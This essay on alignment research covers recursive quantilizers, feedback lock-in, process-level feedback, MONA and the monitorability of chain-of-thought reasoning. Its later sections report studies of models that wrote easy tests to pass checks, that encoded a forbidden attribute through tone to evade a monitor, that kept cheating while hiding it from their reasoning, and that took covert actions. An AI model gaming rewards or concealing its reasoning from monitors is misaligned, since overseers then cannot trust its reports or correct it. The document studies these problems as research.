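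The design in *Learning Normativity* had two faults. First, it turned each piece of feedback into a permanent adjustment that the system couldn't revise when it learned more about what people mean. Second, a harmful system at an early stage could choose successors that looked innocent but had subtle bugs. Feedback on the final result would never reach the harmful system, because it would no longer be part of that result.

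### Systems that choose their successors

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski published in December 2020, tries to fix both faults. Here the quantilizer chooses between question-answering systems. Each of these can answer ordinary questions, such as how to summarise an article. It can also say which question-answering systems it would be safe to choose from and how to score them. The ideal version works like this:

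1. People supply a safe distribution of question-answering systems and a value function. This value function scores each system against all the human feedback, taken literally.
2. A quantilizer uses them to produce a new distribution, made up of systems that scored well.
3. One system from the new distribution proposes a safe distribution for the next stage, and another, drawn separately, proposes a value function.
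4. The quantilizer selects again using these proposals, and the process repeats until another stage would change nothing.

Because the systems come from separate draws, none of them evaluates itself, and each may notice mistakes that another missed.

The first value function, which people supply, can be crude. Demski suggests one that turns explicit ratings into a score and ignores written comments. The systems it selects are supposed to propose better value functions. Suppose a rater gives a summary four out of five and writes "fine, if you already know the drug". The first value function would count only the good rating, but a later one might infer from the comment that the summary is unsuitable for patients.

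The feedback includes examples of people answering questions, which give the systems most of their general knowledge. People also judge the systems themselves, marking source code or individual steps of reasoning as acceptable or bad. Some examples would be created artificially to show what bad reasoning looks like.

Nobody can run the ideal version, so Demski borrows the structure of iterated amplification, replacing the person who consults the latest model with a quantilizer. Let $Q(S,V)$ be the result of quantilizing with safe distribution $S$ and value function $V$, and let $S_H$ and $V_H$ be the versions that people supply. Then

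$$A_1 = Q(S_H, V_H), \qquad D_n \approx A_n, \qquad A_{n+1} = Q(S_x, V_y)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are systems drawn separately from $D_n$. Computing $A_n$ is the amplification step. In the distillation step, developers train a faster model, $D_n$, to imitate the result. If distillation were perfect, repeating these steps would lead to the same end point as the ideal.

Human feedback appears only in $S_H$ and $V_H$, at the first stage. Demski notes that the procedure assumes "all human feedback is available from the beginning". He says realistic training should be more interactive, with people observing the intermediate systems and adding data to correct their problems. He thinks the vast majority of the data on how to evaluate systems may come from this interaction.

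Demski warns against amplifying too soon. With very little human input, the systems have too little information to pursue anything coherent, and repeated amplification produces nonsense. With a moderate amount, they may become capable and harmful. With enough, he hopes they will end up well aligned however far the process continues. Because it is hard to provide enough input in advance, he would alternate between adding feedback and amplifying, and avoid amplifying a system further than its training supports. He admits that this limit is hard to determine.

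### Listening and reinterpreting

Demski has two aims that seem to conflict. He wants robust listening, which means that the system never reaches a state in which it entirely fails to respond to people. He also wants the system to be free to reinterpret any feedback in light of what people probably meant, but a system with that freedom could decide that "stop" means "carry on".

His solution separates the aims by stage. The first stage always applies feedback literally. If people see a system do something stupid and add feedback against it, the first quantilization will rule out systems that behave that way. People can also rule out systems that fail to penalise the behaviour in others. Later stages may interpret the same feedback less literally, but they contain only descendants of the systems that the literal reading allowed.

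This works in the ideal version because it takes account of all the feedback at the first stage. In practice, a new complaint may arrive after five stages, when the system already interprets complaints in its own way. Demski acknowledges that such a system could easily start ignoring feedback on important matters if it was sure that people were mistaken. He therefore suggests restarting from scratch often early in training, so that the first stage can include the new feedback too.

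### How risk builds up across stages

The earlier figure of one in 100 for 100 choices assumes that the base distribution is equally safe each time. In Demski's scheme, people vouch only for the first base distribution. Suppose the systems chosen at the first stage are dangerous one time in 10,000, and the safe distribution proposed at each stage is dangerous as often as the systems that propose it. With $q = 0.01$, the limit on the risk at the second stage is one in 100. At the third stage the limit is a probability of 1, so it no longer constrains the risk.

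Demski sees a possible way out if each stage produces systems that are better at recognising danger, because the risk could then fall from stage to stage. If it started at one in 10,000 and halved at each stage, the total would stay below one in 5,000 however many stages there were. But he couldn't show that the improvement would be large enough. The systems would also have to estimate the risk themselves, so one bad estimate could undermine all the later stages.

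Good systems may also be rarer than dangerous ones. Suppose one system in a billion is capable and well aligned, and one in a million is capable and harmful. To find the good ones, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion. The limit $c/q$ is then 1,000, which is useless because no probability can be greater than one.

In the comments, Demski proposed starting with a system that is already good and letting the quantilizer choose only between small modifications of it. It would then be enough for harmful modifications to be rare. But "small" is hard to define. A modified system might give the same answers as before to every question but one, and answer that one by recommending a successor with the opposite values.

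These problems made Demski suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. His disagreement with Shah about feedback doesn't depend on quantilizers, because Shah's worry seems to apply to any system that learns how to interpret the feedback it receives.

### Shah's worry about lock-in

Shah objected that the ideal takes its feedback all at once. Demski replied that he intended the procedure to be interactive, although he hadn't emphasised how that would work. He didn't think people could give very good feedback on reasoning without seeing real examples of it.

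Shah accepted this but pointed to a problem that interaction alone doesn't solve. If the first feedback determines how the system interprets the rest, a mistake in it could produce a system that ignores all later feedback. This is a form of lock-in, though people may keep objecting to it, unlike Bob, who was happy with his conspiracy theories.

Demski answered that developers could, in principle, restart the whole training process after each interaction, pooling all the feedback so far so that new feedback got the same treatment as old. He accepted that this would be intractable in practice but thought real systems should try to approximate it. One way would be to teach a system to aim for the result that restarting would have produced. He conceded that people would have to teach it this early, before it had learned to disregard them, so Shah's point still stood.

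This puzzled Shah, who had thought the purpose of Demski's scheme was to let early feedback improve the interpretation of later feedback. He thought that if the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad outcome, but if it doesn't, the system can't consistently get better at interpreting feedback over time.

Demski replied that the improvement comes from processing the same pool of feedback several times. People's literal value function processes the whole pool and helps to produce $D_1$. The systems in $D_1$ interpret feedback slightly better, so they process the pool again and help to produce $D_2$, and so on. People then use the resulting system for a while, add their new feedback to the pool and start again.

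Shah still thought the first few pieces of feedback would determine $D_1$, which might lock in a bad interpretation. Demski said this was true of the system in his post but not of one that restarts, because all the feedback so far determines the new $D_1$. Shah didn't follow this and suspected they had different procedures in mind. He said he would have to write out pseudocode to find the misunderstanding, but didn't think it was worth the trouble. Demski agreed, and the exchange ended.

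### Restarting in a small example

The pseudocode and example below are a new reconstruction of the two procedures, and neither Shah nor Demski has checked them. The reconstruction omits quantilization and keeps only the part in dispute. A "reader" is whatever currently interprets the feedback.

```
continue_training(items, in order of arrival):
    reader = literal_reader
    for each item:
        reader = reader, updated on the item as it understands it
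    return reader

restart_training(pool of all items so far):
    reader = literal_reader
    repeat several times:
        reader = new reader, trained on the whole pool
                 as the current reader understands it
    return reader
```

Suppose that the summarising company receives four pieces of feedback:

- **A:** "Complaints are jokes." The rater meant this about one playful conversation, but recorded it as a general rule.
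- **B:** "This summary invents a dosage."
- **C:** "Stop laughing off complaints."
- **D:** "You should have taken that complaint seriously."

The literal reader accepts every item. A reader that has learned that complaints are jokes ignores B, C and D, which are all complaints. Each reader decides whether complaints are jokes or serious by counting the items it accepts. A counts towards "joke", and C and D count towards "serious". The reader takes complaints to be serious unless more of the items it accepts count towards "joke".

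| Latest item | Continuing: complaints are | Restarting: literal count, joke to serious | Restarting: complaints are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | jokes | 1–0 | jokes |
| B | jokes | 1–0 | jokes |
| C | jokes | 1–1 | serious |
| D | jokes | 1–2 | serious |

With continued training, A alone causes the harm. The system dismisses the complaint about the dosage, then dismisses any complaints about that dismissal, however many there are. If the same items arrive in the order C, D, A, B, the count is 2–0 before A arrives and 2–1 afterwards. The system then takes B seriously and corrects the dosage, so whether patients read an invented dose depends on the order of the four remarks.

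Restarting gives the same final answer for all 24 orders, because the literal reader always starts with the same pool. The system still misinterprets complaints after A and B, but C can correct it. The interpretation can also improve within each run. Once a reader has learned that complaints are serious, it could reread the pool and infer that A applied to only one conversation. This answers Shah's dilemma, because the readings happen in an order that lets later ones improve on earlier ones, even though the order in which people gave the feedback doesn't matter.

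Shah was still right that something has to come first. Suppose A was a box that the rater ticked, while B, C and D were written comments. Demski's suggested initial value function, which ignores comments, would use only A and so treat complaints as jokes. The next value function might interpret written English perfectly, but it would have learned to treat these comments as jokes. Every restart would end the same way, even with 3,000 such comments in the pool. To correct the system, somebody would have to tick another box, delete A or replace the initial value function.

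Restarting therefore moves the danger from the earliest feedback to the first interpreter. This is an improvement because a developer can examine and test a simple, literal interpreter before training starts, but can't know which early remark will turn out to be harmful. She should make sure that the interpreter accepts corrections in every form people are likely to use, and that a few mistaken pieces of feedback can't override those corrections.

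The history of training still matters even when the order of the feedback in the pool doesn't, because the pool's contents also depend on what people happened to see. If an early system never showed anyone its medical summaries, nobody would have complained about an invented dosage, and restarting wouldn't add that complaint to the pool.

The main drawback is cost. If the company adds feedback every week for a year and restarts each time, it has to pay for 52 full training runs. Ordinary RLHF can avoid much of this cost by retraining only the reward model on the pooled labels, as Stiennon and colleagues did. The formula for interpreting comparisons is fixed, so this kind of lock-in doesn't arise, but the reward model also doesn't learn to interpret comparisons better. In Demski's scheme, the same systems interpret feedback and answer questions, so there is no separate reward model to retrain.

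Restarting mostly at the beginning, as Demski suggests, would require far fewer stages of amplification. If the company restarted after each of 20 batches and ran ten stages every time, it would run 200 stages. If it ran only one stage after each of the first 19 batches and ten after the last, it would run 29. But it would see less of how the fully amplified system behaved while collecting feedback, so it might still need another restart later.

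### Does a method have to work at any level of capability?

Shah and Demski also disagreed about whether anyone needs a scheme this ambitious. Shah suggested in his review that a fixed method of interpreting feedback might be good enough. Demski asked whether such a method could keep working however capable the system became, and expected any fixed method to break eventually.

Their example was Boltzmann rationality, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The Bradley-Terry formula is the version for two options. The model implies that the option people choose most often is the best. If 70% of raters prefer a confident summary with the wrong dosage, the formula scores it about 0.85 higher than the correct one. Demski thought a powerful system relying on this model would form dramatically wrong ideas about human values, especially where mistakes are more common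 than correct choices.

Shah agreed that the model would fail eventually and proposed updating it as systems become more capable. He also pointed out that a trained system can interpret instructions more carefully than the formula used to train it. OpenAI's summarising project, for example, used Boltzmann rationality, but the same method could train a language model to work out what people mean by an instruction.

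Shah rejected the idea that developers need a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems. He argued that it would be enough to notice when a method fails, fix it and continue, provided that the system doesn't prevent the repair. He suggested keeping a list of situations in which a system may act and having it fall back on a safe, simple policy everywhere else. The summarising company could allow news articles at first, add medical ones after testing, and have the system return the original text otherwise. If the list was too short, the system would fail to do some useful work, and the company would notice this without anyone getting hurt.

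Demski worried about systems only slightly more capable than people. Society often rewards the best performer far more than the second best, so a system that wrote slightly better than any human author might gain enormous influence. If its values were somewhat wrong, it could cause lasting harm through subtle choices, such as steering alignment research in an unhelpful direction. Shah replied that this example assumes developers have already failed. Before releasing the system, they could inspect its reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier systems to help them understand it. He expected that any harmful tendencies that escaped these checks would probably have little effect on the system's behavior.

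Demski's crux was whether developers would know how capable the system was. Tools suited to a system five times as intelligent as a person might fail on a more intelligent one, and performance on tasks can be a misleading measure of capability. GPT-3 imitated many kinds of people moderately well, which suggested to him that it had more knowledge than its performance in any single role revealed. Shah thought safety methods might keep working when developers increased computing power, model size or data by several orders of magnitude. Neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement.

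Shah's approach is easier to implement because it doesn't require a complete theory of how to interpret feedback. But it depends on noticing failures, and a system that misreads complaints makes its own failures harder to notice. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly supports both positions, since the company's tests missed the flattery before release but it could restore the old version within days. Demski accepted that developers might not need his scheme at the outset if they could keep aligning slightly more capable systems with slightly better tools. They could use it later, once they had a system capable and trustworthy enough to start from.

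## When feedback on reasoning could be given in advance

Shah left open one way that schemes that collect all their feedback at the start could work, which is if most of that feedback is process-level. For instance, an instruction to check every dosage against the source article works just as well for a drug invented after the instruction was written.

### Feedback with no exempt level

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski asks for feedback on the whole process that leads to an answer, not just the steps of a solution. This includes feedback on the part of the system that handles feedback.

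Demski wants a single level that accepts feedback about itself. In the obvious two-level design, the lower level writes summaries, and the upper level reads people's comments on how the lower one reasons and adjusts it. If the upper level has picked up a bad habit, such as discounting comments from nurses, people can't correct it. Adding a third level wouldn't help, because people couldn't correct that one either.

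One reader suggested that a system could log its thoughts and have a component read the log, judge it, and modify the rest of the system and occasionally the component itself. The reader recognized that the component might disable itself by accident. Demski's further concern is that the system's trust in an idea would depend partly on what that idea implies about which ideas to trust. It is unclear how new evidence should change beliefs that depend on themselves in this way.

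Demski also wants the system to generalise from people's objections, because they can't inspect every line of reasoning. Suppose a system is weighing three accounts of what earns a good rating. It gives two forms of flattery a probability of 20% each and accuracy 60%. A person discovers the first form of flattery and rules it out. Under the usual rules of probability, the system scales up the remaining probabilities until they total 100%, so accuracy rises to 75% and the other form of flattery to 25%. Her objection to one form of flattery has therefore raised the probability of the other. Demski wants the objection to count against both, but then the system needs its own idea of what was wrong with the first, and people must be able to correct that idea too.

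Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with two other researchers, points out that a level that judges itself would depend heavily on the starting assumptions people give it. Two such systems might examine themselves and reach different conclusions about what people want.

### Why advice about reasoning might last

The car analogy is an argument for continuing feedback, but it also contains a rule that somebody wrote once. The programmer who set $u_t = -e_t$ did not have to predict the gusts that would push the car, because her rule turns the latest sensor reading into a correction. Advice about reasoning can work the same way. For example, someone can write "If two sources disagree about a dose, report both" without knowing which sources will disagree.

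One piece of advice can also apply in many parts of a system. Demski's example is advice on sensible probabilistic reasoning. A summariser that learns to track its uncertainty can do so when reading an article, estimating what readers want, and deciding how far to trust a rater.

Process-level feedback could also exclude manipulation that results don't reveal. Demski describes a system that defines what people value as whatever their feedback indicates. This definition predicts ratings very well, but it excludes the concept of manipulation, since approval won by manipulation is still approval. No number of ratings would count against the definition. Bob, for instance, sincerely approved of his conspiracy theories. But someone who could read the system's plan to convert him and so earn his high ratings could object before Bob saw anything.

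### What people miss in the abstract

Shah doubts that people are good at this kind of feedback. He argues that when they think abstractly, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. Suppose the summarising company decides that experts should get shorter summaries. That seems reasonable until somebody sees that a heart specialist's summary leaves out the warning about children because the system assumed she knew it.

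Demski agreed that this is a significant barrier, but said that people don't have to supply feedback at every level of abstraction, even though his system must be able to use it at every level. Shah asked whether he would then accept a scheme that stopped at the fifth level, if people turned out to be unable to help beyond it. Demski said it would depend, and that in some scenarios such a finding would significantly change his mind. But if people were held back only by their working memory, he would want the system to work out what they would have advised with more of it. He admits this needs care, because the most natural way to extend the advice of people who get confused at high levels is to imitate their confusion.

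He had also conceded that people need to see a system's actual processing before they can judge it well. *Learning Normativity* adds that they would need powerful tools for this, and might still be able to label only very simple examples. The system would then have to extend those labels to reasoning that no person can follow. If it started out with harmful tendencies, it could extend the labels in a harmful way. Even running a harmful line of reasoning long enough to evaluate it might be unsafe.

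None of this settles whether early advice works, but experiments can show how much it achieves in simple cases.

### Marking steps in mathematics

Mathematics suits such experiments because raters can usually agree on whether a step is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on word problems for schoolchildren. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer was reached with at least one wrong step.

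The study used two forms of process-level feedback. One was worked solutions that people had written in advance, which the model learned to imitate. The other was labels on 1,560 of the model's own attempts, in which raters marked the first major mistake. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a vote or a reward model picked one.

| Human input on reasoning | How the model's answer was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
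|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, then training on final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Thousands of worked solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Thousands of worked solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions and labels on the model's steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, process-level feedback barely changes the number of wrong answers but greatly reduces bad reasoning behind right ones. A developer who checked only answers would have missed most of the benefit.

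The last two rows are more relevant to timing. Labels on the model's own steps seem to have added little to the worked solutions that people had supplied beforehand. Raters checked only 200 right answers per model, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions, which is smaller than the disagreement between raters.

The reward model in the third row was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with raters' labels on steps than with the correctness of the answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In short arithmetic problems, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model can learn a lot about steps from answers alone. But a medical summariser can reason badly for years before anyone finds out.

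*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and a model based on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 98% give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 30%, the score is 0.25.

This reward model picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Because the two models were trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which the large reward model replaced human labellers and both kinds of feedback covered the same solutions. Training on feedback about steps still worked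 clearly better than training on feedback about final answers.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" collected almost all its labels in ten rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained the reward model and used it to find convincing wrong solutions for people to label next. In the smaller experiments, choosing convincing solutions made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient, but the researchers trained the model that selected those solutions only once. When they retrained it repeatedly, training became unstable and the results were no better. They expected repeated retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for it.

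Early experience did improve the labelling procedure. At first, labellers compared several alternatives for each step and could write their own. They spent much of their time on long, dull solutions, a problem nobody had foreseen, so the researchers switched to complete solutions and had labellers stop at the first mistake.

These results are encouraging for process-level feedback given early, but they do not test whether a model trained on that feedback would learn to exploit it. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, so it could not learn to exploit the labels. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a step-level reward model can exploit its faults and raise their scores without reasoning any better. Over-optimisation therefore remains a danger even when each step is marked.

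Human labels on steps are also expensive, and many developers now estimate them instead. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. If seven of ten attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.7. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the same approach has spread to systems that take actions, where developers often can't tell whether a single action was correct and must judge it by the eventual outcome. These scores are attached to steps, but they are outcome feedback and contain no human judgment of the reasoning.

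### Approving a step before its results are known

Shah is the senior author of *MONA*, which presents a training method that forbids exactly this kind of scoring. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. MONA rewards an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ only for its immediate result, $r^I$, and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later, $r^A$:

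$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a_i) = r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the action led to, so a strategy that helps only through later steps gets no extra approval at the first step unless the overseer can see why it is a good idea.

In one experiment, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A fixed judge checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for passing them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn the full 0.1, and the programs that follow earn 0.95 and 0.6 respectively. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.05 and the thorough ones with 0.7, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with only their own 0.1. In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests and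 programs that passed them but failed better tests. The model trained with MONA had lower measured scores but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions then depended on nationality, whereas those of the model trained with MONA did not.

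The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. They once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, which encouraged mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone.

Fixed models, rather than people, judged the steps during training. The judge that checked the tests was given written instructions, so all the human input came before training. Both training methods used the same judges, and neither judge could detect the strategy that MONA prevented. This is the best experimental support for the idea that process-level feedback given in advance can rule out manipulation that results do not reveal. The feedback failed under ordinary training but worked under MONA because MONA also changed what the policy could gain from later steps.

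The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the outcome determined approval. The model in training learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. A step-level score based on trial completions would have the same weakness.

MONA also gives up some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers expect MONA to reach lower measured rewards in general and do not recommend it for current systems. MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns memorised answers. A policy can still gain by flattering the overseer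 or misleading them about the current step.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with approval from a learned model. Camera Dropbox is a small simulated world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, which Heath reused, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It may have learned too little even to cheat, so it is still unclear how well an approver trained on early human judgments would work.

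### Can anyone read the reasoning?

MONA limits what a policy gains from hidden plans, but most process-level feedback needs readable reasoning. Current models usually write a chain of thought, text they produce while working on an answer. Raters or other models can check this text, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions to test whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Feedback on visible reasoning can therefore make that reasoning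 less reliable as evidence for later feedback.

The reasoning may also become harder to read from one model to the next. According to Gizmodo, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues signed a 2025 paper that called visible reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the model card, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. It was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

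Forkast, a trade publication, reports how well two models can control what their written reasoning contains, with Sol at 16.1% and Astra at 60.9%. Greater control makes monitoring harder, because a model can more easily leave out whatever the monitor is looking for, though Forkast presents the increase as an improvement.

OpenAI's findings show that Astra could evade a monitor, but they give little reason to think that it often does so unprompted. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides one line of reasoning inside text about something else, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Its tests also suggest that, overall, Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

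Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same internal layers several times before producing a word, so more of the model's work is not written out as text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged Pachocki to lead an effort to set an industry standard.

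This creates a kind of distribution shift for early feedback that can occur even if the advice stays correct. Suppose the summarising company tells its system never to consider how much a patient can pay, and checks this by reading the chain of thought. The rule is still right after the company moves to a new model. But if the new model does more of its reasoning without text, a clean record of checks is weaker evidence that it follows the rule.

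### Principles that developers write down

Written principles are the closest that large developers come to giving process-level feedback in advance. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles. A model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then to compare pairs of answers. These comparisons help to train a reward model. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, while the model compared them for harmlessness. The only human judgment in the model's new comparisons came from the principles and from whatever the model had learned earlier.

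Those principles mostly describe good answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, also trains the model to reason about the rules. A model given the safety rules writes examples of reasoning that refer to them, a judge model filters the examples, and another model learns from them to reason the same way without being given the rules. In the reinforcement learning that follows, OpenAI gives the judge the answers but not the reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to write misleading reasoning. People therefore set the rules in advance, and nothing in the last stage directly judges whether the model's reasoning follows them.

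Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was mainly a list of separate principles. The version published in January 2026 keeps a few absolute prohibitions but spends most of its length on reasons, because Anthropic expects a model that understands those reasons to do better in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic was also worried about what a model might learn from narrow rules. A model that must always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings might learn to protect itself before helping anyone. Shah's concern about abstract advice applies here too, since the rule seems harmless until somebody thinks about particular conversations.

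Claude models use the constitution to write training examples and rank answers, so the text affects many judgments that no person makes. Anthropic nevertheless describes it as a document that it will keep revising. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in May 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. In October of that year, about three years after people began using ChatGPT, it expanded the guidance on users' mental health, including signs of delusion and mania, and in December it added principles for users under 18. The companies with the most experience of writing such texts evidently don't expect to get them right in one attempt.

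A developer can find many conflicts between principles before training, but only by working through concrete cases. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote requests in which two reasonable principles conflict, such as being useful to a business and being fair to its customers, and gave them to twelve leading models. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models differed sharply. Frequent violations of OpenAI's Model Spec by its own models were 5 to 13 times as common in these cases. Some of the cases exposed contradictions or gaps in the Spec, and models asked to judge whether answers complied with it often disagreed.

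There is also evidence that a short text on how to reason can improve behavior in new situations. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach two models a few principles against deceiving people or acting in secret. In tests unlike the training, covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often that somebody might be testing them, and the researchers showed that this awareness by itself reduced covert actions. The improvement may therefore be smaller when a model believes that nobody is watching.

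### What the summarising company could settle early

The best candidates for early process-level feedback are rules about how to use information that will arrive later, such as "compare every dosage with the source" or "ask before leaving out a warning". The company should be more careful with a rule such as "doctors want short summaries", because it contains a claim about customers that may stop being true, even though it sounds like advice about method.

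Before finalizing any rule, the company should have people apply it to real summaries, including some where it conflicts with another rule. A rule about brevity and a rule about warnings may each seem sensible alone, but someone has to decide which takes priority when a summary has room for one more sentence. If raters can't agree on whether a step is right, the company has no stable judgment to record in advance.

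Giving feedback on reasoning in advance also requires either reasoning that people can check or a training method that doesn't reward the policy for hiding its reasoning. Fixed approval of each step can work if the approval doesn't depend on results and no single step can do serious harm. A company that switches to another model should repeat its checks even if every rule stays the same.

Finally, it can measure whether a rule still works. Suppose an automated judge applies the rule, and at launch raters agree with it on 90% of 400 reasoning steps. If they agree on only 80% of 400 new steps a year later, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the company should find out whether the judge, the model or the customers have changed. A drop to 88% could easily be due to chance. The raters should judge the steps before seeing the automated verdicts, and their sample should include new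 kinds of article and new groups of customers, because a rule that works on familiar cases could fail on unfamiliar ones.
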